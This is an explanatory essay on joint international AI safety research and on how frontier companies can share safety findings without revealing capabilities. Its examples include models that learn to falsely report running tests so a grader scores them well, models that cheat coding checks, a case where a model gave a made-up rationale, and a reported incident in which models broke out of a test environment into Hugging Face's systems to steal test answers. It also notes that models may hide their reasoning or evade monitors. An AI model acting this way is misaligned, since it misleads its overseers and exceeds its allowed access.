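# Joint International Research on AI Alignment and Verification, and How Companies Can Share Safety Findings While Protecting Capabilities

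## What a safety finding is, and why sharing one can give something away

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. AI verification is the work of checking whether claims about an AI system, its training or its hardware are true. Both fields produce knowledge that could help anyone who builds or relies on advanced AI, in any country. Much of that knowledge sits with frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models. These companies, most of which are based in the United States or China, compete with one another, and so do the two countries' governments. Supporters of joint international research and of sharing between companies want this knowledge to be used more widely, but critics object that an account of how a company made its model safer can also help a rival build a stronger one.

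### Alignment, interpretability and verification

Developers train a large AI model rather than writing it line by line. A program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well on measures the developers have chosen. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model. But the weights come with no explanation, so developers learn what training has produced largely by testing the model afterwards.

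A model's capabilities are what it can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. A model may be able to write working attack software yet refuse every request for it, while a much weaker model may flatter its users into bad decisions. Alignment concerns these tendencies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities against human intentions, values or norms. Some definitions of alignment also require a system's goals and values to match those of its makers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, points out that scientists still do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. In practice, alignment research is therefore mostly about behaviour.

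Interpretability means working out from a model's internal activity what it is computing and why. The model's own explanation is not enough, because it may not give the real reason for an answer. Casper and Mindermann describe language models that picked up on the fact that the right answer in a multiple-choice test was always "B", used this to answer, and then presented a logical argument as the reason for their choice. Some developers now use interpretability alongside other alignment tests and to monitor models in operation, but it is still unclear whether it works better than simpler methods.

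Verification has two meanings. In software engineering, formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for any technical procedure that can certify a claim about an AI system or its resources, including a state's claim that it is complying with an international agreement. The claim might be that a training run used no more than a certain amount of computing power, or that a data centre is where its owner says it is. The paper also distinguishes verification from investigation, such as finding out what data a company used to train a model. Verification starts with a given model and a given dataset, and confirms or refutes the claim that the model was trained on that dataset. Formal proof is one possible tool for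 this, but Casper and Mindermann judge that it cannot yet give strong assurances about how frontier models behave, so most claims about AI need other kinds of evidence.

### Five kinds of finding

A safety finding is any result that helps make AI safer. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes how the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, should decide what to share with their counterparts abroad. She asks whether each item contains sensitive or proprietary information, and whether a leak could advance capabilities or endanger national security. The institutes would share items that raise neither concern by default, decide doubtful ones case by case, and withhold the rest or share them only with chosen allies. Her categories are broad, as she acknowledges, and a single finding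 often contains material for all three.

An incident report describes a case in which an AI system failed or somebody misused it. Other developers with similar systems can look for the same failure, and safety institutes can track how often each kind of incident occurs. Existing public databases rely on news articles, according to Bucknall and colleagues, so they miss incidents that never became public. How much a report gives away depends on its level of detail. Thurnherr would share definitions of an incident freely but hold back full reports of break-ins at frontier developers, because a reader could use them to find weak defences and steal a model.

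An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Developers and institutes can both use one, and some parts of it give away much more than others. General testing standards and software for running tests, such as the British institute's *Inspect* platform, fall into Thurnherr's default group. The detailed method is more sensitive, because a good test of a dangerous ability includes techniques for drawing it out. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". The instruction raised performance on many tasks and became useful to evaluators, and developers then wrote it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Results are also sensitive, because a high score can point a competitor towards a line of research it had thought unpromising, and sharing a score before a model's release reveals to the market what is coming.

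Anyone with access to a model's internals can use an interpretability tool on it. For a closed model, that is only the developer, while for a model whose weights are free to download, it is anybody. The tool itself doesn't have to reveal anything about the model its makers tested it on, but their findings do. For example, some methods trace a behaviour back to particular training examples, so a company that published such a trace for its own model would be publishing pieces of its training data.

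Safeguards are protections such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers or a monitor that watches what an AI agent does. A description of a better filter could help every company that offers a model to the public, but an attacker could also study it for gaps. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) add in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned model might use information about its monitoring to evade it. They also describe a narrower form of sharing, in which Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their filters. The testers found ways around the filters, some using ciphers, and the companies strengthened them in response. A few safeguards, however, give away almost nothing when shared. Casper and Mindermann single out filters that remove child sexual abuse material and bioweapon protocols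 from training data. These filters are easy to share and protect against content that no developer benefits from.

Only an organisation that trains models can apply a new training method, so its most likely users are the company's direct competitors. Sharing a training method also reveals more than sharing other kinds of safety findings. Thurnherr puts algorithmic secrets and extensive knowledge of a company's development process in her most restricted group. The method may also improve the model in ways unrelated to safety, a side effect known as a capability externality.

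How much sharing any of this weakens the company's position depends on what the reader already knows as well as on the contents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says of trade secrets that a company can publish what its competitors already know with little or no harm to its position. This is hard to apply because companies do not know exactly what their competitors know.

### The grader fault

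Suppose a company discovers that a step in its training teaches models to deceive their graders. The step uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Here the tasks are long programming jobs, and the grader is a second model that reads the finished code and the first model's account of its work. Accounts that mention successful tests score well, whether or not the model ran any tests. Over many thousands of attempts, false accounts become more common, and the company later finds its models making similar claims to customers. "Deceive" here means only that the model makes statements that lead the grader to give a wrong score, and that training has made such statements more frequent, without implying anything about what the model wants.

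The company is invented, but similar faults have occurred in real models. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned during reinforcement learning to cheat the automatic checks on programming tasks. Its score on a measure of deception involving tools rose during training, while a comparison model's score fell.

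In July 2026 OpenAI described a way of measuring something similar. Researchers take two copies of one model and train each on invented documents about a feature of coding style, *f*. For one copy, the documents state that the grader (*G*) prefers the feature and that an opposing authority (*D*) prefers its opposite; for the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies show the feature:

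$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy used the feature in 80 answers out of 100 and the second in 30, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A larger gap means that the model tends more strongly to do whatever the grader rewards. OpenAI applied the measure to saved versions of a model from successive points in an o3 training run and found that this tendency grew. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, so the result does not show how a finished product would behave. For sharing, the test's design matters more than the result, because another developer could run the test on its own models without learning what tasks or rewards OpenAI had used.

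The invented company's finding is harder to separate into what can be shared and what should be protected. The table lists what another developer would need to know to avoid the fault, next to what the full account would reveal.

| Part of the finding | What another developer needs | What the full account adds |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Models report tests they never ran | Transcripts showing which tasks the company trains on |
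| Test | Tasks on which a log of the model's actions can confirm or refute its report | Scores for the company's own models, including unreleased ones |
| Cause | The grader rewards the report and never sees the log | The source of the tasks, the scoring formula, the choice of grader, the place of the step in training and the computing power it takes |
| Remedy | Show the grader the log, and avoid repairs that only hide the fault | The new scoring formula and its effect on the model's performance |

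The last row includes a warning because one tempting repair is to penalise the model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating. Casper and Mindermann caution that models may learn to obscure their reasoning under that kind of pressure. The company's failed repairs could be as useful to others as the successful one.

The cause is the part of the finding that is hard to share without revealing the training method. A notice saying only that reinforcement learning can teach deception would be safe to publish but nearly useless, since published experiments already show this. To say when the fault appears, the company has to mention that it trains on long programming jobs, uses a model as the grader, and counts a written report towards the score. Competitors that already train this way need the warning at once, and would learn very little about the company from it that they could not have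 guessed. But a public notice would also reach competitors that have never thought of the step, and give them an outline of how to do it.

Charnock and colleagues describe a similar danger in disclosures about the AI models that companies use in their own research. These could show where in the training process a model is used and for what purpose, or alert competitors to a new use. Details of computing power could reveal a company's research strategy. They think companies could remove most of the risk by publishing short summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside assessors. That may well satisfy an overseer who wants to know whether a company is being careful, but it may not be enough for an engineer at another company who has to find the same flaw in a different system.

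### Forms of cooperation, and four positions

Companies or states might do more about the grader fault than publish a warning. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared viewpoints or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel. "Collaboration" means pursuing shared goals jointly, and "cooperation" covers both. Their example of coordination is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to steer AI towards good uses, without a joint effort to act on it. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the US and UK AI safety institutes. Scholars do not agree on these terms, but the distinction can affect how much companies have to tell one another. Companies that each promise to look for the grader fault in their own training are coordinating, and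 each can keep the details of its training private. If their engineers build the test together, they are collaborating and will probably have to share more.

There are four competing positions on who should share what with whom. The first is that many countries should fund safety research together and share the results. The second is that the leading AI companies should exchange safety findings even while they compete on everything else. The third is that cooperation should extend to rival states, starting with research on how to verify each other's claims. The fourth is that whoever produces safety research should limit who receives the results, because they can strengthen a competitor or an adversary.

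## The case for research funded jointly by many countries

Supporters of joint funding start from the economics of public goods. A public good, such as street lighting, is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and its producer cannot easily withhold it from people who have not paid. Published safety research fits this definition fairly well. If a developer finds a way to stop its grader from rewarding false reports and publishes the method, every other developer can use it for free. Each developer therefore has a reason to wait for somebody else to do the work, and the world ends up with less research than would be worth paying for.

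### A project that nobody will pay for alone

Suppose a safety project costs 1 and would be worth 0.4 to each of five developers. A developer that paid for the whole project would lose 0.6, so none of them does. Yet the five together would gain 2 from spending 1. The same problem arises whenever the cost *c* is greater than the benefit *b* to one developer but smaller than the benefit to all *n* of them:

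$$b < c < nb$$

If the five developers split the cost evenly, each pays 0.2 and gains a net 0.2. But a developer gains more if the others pay and it doesn't.

| Developers who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | none left |

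Joint funding can work without every country, because three payers are enough. A group of exactly three is also fairly stable. If one drops out, the other two would lose money by continuing, so the project ends. With four or five payers, any one of them can leave and hope that the rest continue. Within a country, the government can solve this problem by taxing everyone and funding the research itself. No government can tax other countries, so countries usually rely instead on an agreement that each will pay if enough others do.

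The sum counts only the developers, but people who use AI systems, or who would suffer from a serious accident, also benefit from safety research. Many of them live in countries with no frontier developer. Counting them strengthens the case for public funding, and for funding from several governments.

Other omissions weaken the argument. The project might fail. With an even chance of success, its expected benefit to the five developers would be 1, which only equals the cost. The calculation also assumes that a developer loses nothing when its rivals gain. Suppose each rival made safer by the project wins customers worth 0.05 from a given developer. With four rivals, the developer loses 0.2, which cancels its gain from splitting the cost five ways. Developers can also keep findings secret, so safety knowledge becomes a public good only once someone releases it.

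Developers also don't all benefit equally. If one of them stood to gain 1.2 from the project, it would pay for the whole project and the other four would benefit for free. This is partly why companies already do a lot of alignment research, since a model that follows instructions is a better product. Research that brings in no customers, such as methods for checking whether another country is keeping an agreement, is more likely to be underfunded.

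### The Venice funds

In September 2024, scientists and policy scholars meeting in Venice proposed a way to pay for that kind of research. The meeting was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior researchers from China and the West. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, the participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They spent three days discussing how to enforce limits on AI development drawn up at an earlier meeting in Beijing.

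IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls AI safety a public good because the risks are global. It uses the term more loosely than an economist would, and does not discuss who would be tempted to let others pay. The signatories ask states to treat AI safety as an area of scientific cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities, and to support it through a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds.

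The signatories want governments, philanthropists and companies all to contribute, so that no single funder can steer the research. They don't specify an amount, but say that the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of what the world spends on AI research and development. They also don't say how the funds would be governed, including who would choose the projects and whether a large contributor would get a larger say.

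The funds would pay for basic safety research and for verification methods that protect private information. At first, these methods would let a state check a developer's test results and whether the developer had put its promised safeguards in place. Later, states might use them to check one another's claims, such as a declaration that a large training run is under way. The methods could include independent audits, software that records what was done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. IDAIS wants researchers from different countries to develop these tools together and try to break them, since a government is unlikely to trust a checking device that only its rival has examined.

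### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a much smaller fund, already has some of these features. Britain's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft joined at the same time. The other backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is a backer.

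OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the total, which a developer acting on the calculation above would not have offered. In a British government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the company's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, explains that the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions. OpenAI may also benefit from goodwill with a government that tests its models.

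The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applications. This suggests that more researchers are willing to do the work than there is money to fund, although it doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good. The winners are in eight countries, and the average award is about £450,000.

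The AI Security Institute describes three of the grants. LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in ordinary language that people can inspect. A group that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how rules and incentives shape what an AI system does, including the effects of letting it remember or making it forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working to make the results of the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, more predictable. They will also test whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance. If it can, an alignment grant will have produced a capability externality that any developer could use.

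Britain's AI Security Institute leads the project, and a board of outside experts advises on its direction. The funders keep a role in decisions, as *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. Researchers can apply from any country, subject to checks on the organisation and on money laundering, and can request computing power as well as money.

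A project funded by several countries could still produce results that outsiders cannot read. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), researchers own what they develop, and the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Applicants have to explain how they will share their findings, but the funders decide any limits on publication case by case. Start-ups may receive venture capital instead of a grant, and their investors may want to protect commercial information.

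The British government promised in February that a second round would open in the summer, but none did. The AI Security Institute now says on its page for *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The first round, at £27 million, was also tiny by the industry's standards. Casper and Mindermann expect this year's investment in AI to exceed the annual output of a top-30 national economy, which means hundreds of billions of dollars. The first round amounts to less than 0.01 per cent of that, though the comparison is rough because much of the investment goes into data centres rather than research. The Venice signatories envisaged funding several orders of magnitude larger than the first round.

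### A "CERN for AI"

Grants spread money across many institutions. Some supporters of joint funding would rather concentrate it in one, often called a "CERN for AI" after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that a group of mostly European states funds together. Plans with this name have very different aims.

Lewis Ho and colleagues described the most modest of these in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Their "AI Safety Project" would bring leading researchers together and give them large amounts of computing power. Under agreements with AI developers, the researchers would study the developers' models and work out how to make them more reliable and harder to misuse. Governments could take part, but Ho and colleagues do not think the project has to be purely intergovernmental, because so much of the expertise is in companies and civil society.

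The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has a much more expensive plan. Its *Building CERN for AI* (2025) proposes a European-led laboratory, open to partners such as Britain, Canada and Switzerland, that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. The think tank estimates the cost at roughly €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, more than a thousand times the size of the Alignment Project. The laboratory's aims are to make AI safer and to make Europe less dependent on American companies.

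*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes further and proposes that member states support a single, highly secure laboratory and share the benefits of its work. The laboratory would develop the most advanced AI, and a global moratorium would prohibit anyone else from doing so.

Critics of all these plans worry that a central laboratory would become a capabilities project. It would have the computing power, the staff and possibly the weights to build a frontier model. Governments that had spent billions would want visible results, and a better model is easier to show to voters than a prevented accident. Building strong models is part of the purpose of the Brussels plan, so this is hardly an objection to it. But the plan would add another frontier developer to the race, and its members would be paying for an advantage over non-members as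 well as for a public good.

One reply is to restrict the laboratory's charter to safety and forbid it to train frontier models. That would keep it from joining the race directly, though research on existing models can still reveal ways to improve them. Hausenloy and colleagues instead propose letting the laboratory build frontier models and banning everyone else from doing so, to end the race. The United States and China would both have to accept the ban, and somebody would have to detect any secret project. The Venice funds were meant partly to develop methods for detecting such projects. A laboratory with a monopoly would also hold extraordinary power, and its members would need a way to stop any one of them from taking it over.

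The restricted charter is much easier to put into practice than the other reply. Its weakness is that a laboratory that cannot build frontier models has to borrow them.

### Whether outsiders can study the models that matter

Companies have good reasons not to lend their models, since the weights are worth billions and a leak cannot be undone. Yet some safety problems are almost impossible to study without inside access. In the grader fault, an outsider with ordinary access to the finished model might notice the false reports but could not trace them to the grader without seeing how the company trains its models. More money for outside research doesn't provide that access. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty, that the central laboratory they propose might draw safety researchers away from the companies with the most advanced models.

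Some research, such as Bergemann and Morris's theory of incentives, can be done on paper without access to a model. Much more can be done with models whose weights are downloadable. Casper and Mindermann put these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability in question. In cyber security, the AI Security Institute recently measured a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Outside researchers can therefore study systems about as capable as last year's best. The delay matters more if new kinds of failure appear first in the newest models, which companies use internally before anyone outside can see them.

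Governments have negotiated access to the closed models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation made agreements covering pre-release tests with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The British institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. IDAIS wants states to go beyond voluntary arrangements and require developers to give independent auditors access to their staff, systems and records.

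So the objection is only partly answered. Outsiders can test finished models and do basic research on open ones. But they still know little about how companies train their models, and no fund can buy that information unless the companies or their governments agree to provide it.

### What competitors could study together

Researchers from rival companies and countries have tried to agree on which problems to work on first. In April 2025 Singapore's government invited them to a conference that produced the first Singapore Consensus. Representatives of 11 countries, including the United States and China, attended along with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The physicist Max Tegmark, a contributor, told Euronews (2025) that an AI summit in Paris had left the false impression that people disagree about AI safety.

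They met again on 18 and 19 May 2026. Contributors to the resulting 2026 agenda include people from the same four American developers, from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, and from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes. All took part as individuals, so their agreement does not commit their employers or governments.

Casper and Mindermann present three groups of priorities as critical and do not rank them. The first is to prevent misuse, such as AI-assisted cyber attacks and sexual abuse images, and to help society withstand the misuse that still occurs. The second is safety for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove their safeguards and nobody can recall the files. The third is testing and control for models that resist oversight, for example by detecting tests and behaving differently during them. Developers increasingly use AI to supervise other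 AI, so the agenda also covers ways to check the supervising AI.

Several needs recur across these areas:

- agreed thresholds for how much risk is too much
- secure facilities where outsiders can test models
- shared reporting of incidents
- hardware that lets a company or a state prove it is keeping a commitment without revealing proprietary information

Under the agenda, competitors can safely work together on research if a developer would lose little by sharing the result. Casper and Mindermann call such research "areas of mutual interest" and compare it to the way Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety while competing for orders. They include risk thresholds and certain verification mechanisms, evaluations and risk management standards, but exclude sensitive intellectual property. The list is useful but weighted towards measuring and checking models, whereas much of the work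 on making them safer happens in training, where companies guard their methods most closely.

Agreeing on an agenda also does not fund it. Governments may prefer to spend the money on other things. In the consultations before a United Nations meeting on AI in July 2026, they were the only group to put building up countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States holds about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. Countries that share the remaining tenth may see paying for safety research on models built elsewhere as a luxury. They might still contribute as independent evaluators, or as neutral parties that check agreements between the great powers. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals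 worth about $10 million, includes work on how they could fill these roles.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the American government to back international work on tools, some technical and some for governance, that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It adds that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

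The signatories want the means to slow down later, but are not asking anyone to do so now. Those means include verification research of the kind the Venice group wanted to fund, because a company that agreed to slow its training would want proof that its rivals had done the same. The incentives resemble those in the sum, except that a developer that moves first could lose its market position as well as money. The statement does not specify a budget, which countries should take part, or what they would share.

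The statement appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed a serious security failure, in which two of its models broke out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, links the statement to the alarm that followed the disclosure.

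The number of signatories grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,324 by early August. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government, alongside other developers and the open-source community. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an early count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, together about 4 per cent of the three workforces. Support was therefore broad among senior researchers, but most employees had not signed.

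Those who did sign disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

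## The case for sharing among the leading AI companies

Schulman wants companies to start before the government does, which is close to the second position. Its supporters want the leading developers to exchange safety findings while still competing over products. They argue that a handful of companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, because only they train frontier models and see how the training goes wrong. Engineers at one company could warn the others within days, whereas a new law takes months or years. Although anxiety about AI ran high in Washington in September 2026, Congress was unlikely to pass any AI proposal that year, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

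Supporters also argue that a serious accident at one company would harm the others too. In a press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says that the theft of a frontier model, or a serious loss of control, "won't be contained to a single company". In one incident, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in building them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks every frontier developer should act as if that incident had been its own. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

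A made-up example shows how much a warning could be worth. Suppose four companies each have a 10 per cent chance of a serious accident in a given year, and that the four chances are independent. The chance of at least one accident is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^4 \approx 0.34$$

Suppose one of four companies finds a fault that accounts for half of its risk. If it repairs the fault and tells nobody, the chance of an accident at any of the four falls only to 31 per cent. If it warns the other three, and they have the same fault and repair it, the chance falls to 19 per cent. This calculation leaves out the value of any information the warning gives competitors. It also assumes that an accident at a competitor is bad for the company, which may be wrong if customers blame that competitor and move their business.

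### The "Race to the Top"

Some safety knowledge could spread without any agreement between companies. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how it is supposed to work. When a company publishes a new safety technique, other companies adopt it. Talented people prefer to work for companies with responsible practices, so competitors copy those practices to recruit them. Detailed public analyses of risk help everyone else oversee the industry. Amodei says the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

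His evidence comes mostly from recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is one interested party's account, without figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, and so mislead its competitors about how much the practice matters.

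Recruitment also works better for visible practices than for findings. A candidate can ask whether a company tests its models for deception, but hardly any could ask whether it has repaired a fault in its grader that is unknown outside the company. For findings like that, the race depends on the company choosing to publish, even though it gets nothing specific in return and cannot choose its readers.

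Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as a race towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate. He thinks it is even worse because Amodei concedes that a company can improve others' practices to some extent without being in the lead.

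### Amodei's three-step plan

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies also slow down. One reason was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to improve capabilities slowly enough for safety work to keep up, not to halt training.

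The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei calls this democratic coordination.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

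Democratic coordination involves setting a safety standard and limiting the rate of progress, and the second is much harder. To set a standard, companies have to compare their tests and decide what result is good enough, and each can then apply the standard on its own. To limit the rate of progress, they would also need a common measure of it, such as computing power or scores on capability tests, and a way to detect any company that exceeded the limit. Amodei relies on the embedded evaluators for detection and calls them the key step for making any commitment about pace verifiable.

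If all the companies slow down together, each keeps roughly its place in the market. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would therefore give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment.

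Amodei's claim about the American lead is the weaker one, because the second step would not bind Chinese developers. Some of the strongest models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and the best of these trail closed models by a year at most. A delay of a year or two could use up that lead. Amodei would respond by seeking an understanding with China while keeping American export controls in place, so the second step depends partly on the success of the third.

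Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported his call for a slowdown. By November, however, the proposal had largely changed from a pact between companies to a law. Amodei described the second step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI, and he outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

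### Where companies could share

Companies already have one place to exchange findings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The grader fault might count as a vulnerability, but the new scoring formula that fixed it fits none of the three categories, and neither does any other ordinary improvement to training.

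According to Just Security, the Forum has helped its members share information several times, but they do not include Musk's company SpaceXAI or any start-up or smaller developer. No Chinese company is a member either. Companies can also work together directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a body that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he wanted substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to pay for top technical staff and the computing power needed for large-scale testing. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers.

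OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on this idea with Anthropic and Google. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they originally wanted a federal role. That version came to nothing because too few officials in the Trump administration backed the executive order that the White House had drafted.

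The companies have provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Its standards would reportedly cover how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors become certified. Incident reporting is the most relevant of these to sharing, although a standard for a report's contents does not determine who may read it. The September reports did not describe how the authority would enforce its standards. The companies were still considering candidates for chief executive and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December 2026, the authority is therefore still best treated as a plan.

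The lack of government oversight weakens the comparison with FINRA. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, reviews its rules. FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the business. An AI body without legal backing could also expel a member, but the company could keep selling its models.

The White House then produced its own text, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Such steps would pass information from a company to an assessor, but somebody would still have to warn the company's competitors. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" from the White House and some of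 the leading companies, which lays out a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes it in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, whatever the companies' reasons. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Even without a written contract, companies can break the law by exchanging information that helps them coordinate prices or output.

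| What competitors might do | Usual position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of a vulnerability, attack or attempted theft | Ordinarily lawful | The information is technical and reveals little about prices or plans |
| Write a shared test or technical standard | Ordinarily lawful if the process is open and companies are free not to adopt it | It can improve products, but companies can also use it to exclude a competitor |
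| Research a safety problem together | Usually lawful | Courts weigh its effects, and the research may not happen otherwise |
| Exchange prices, release dates or plans for training runs | Risky | Each company can predict and match what the others will do |
| Refuse together to deal with a developer that rejects their standard | Risky | It may be an illegal boycott |
| Agree to slow development or delay products | Very risky | It limits output and innovation, which competition is meant to encourage |

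The grader fault falls mostly in the upper half of the table. A company could tell its competitors that a grader given only written reports trains models to lie, but it would be unwise to also tell them when its next model will finish training. The federal antitrust agencies took a similar view of computer security in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

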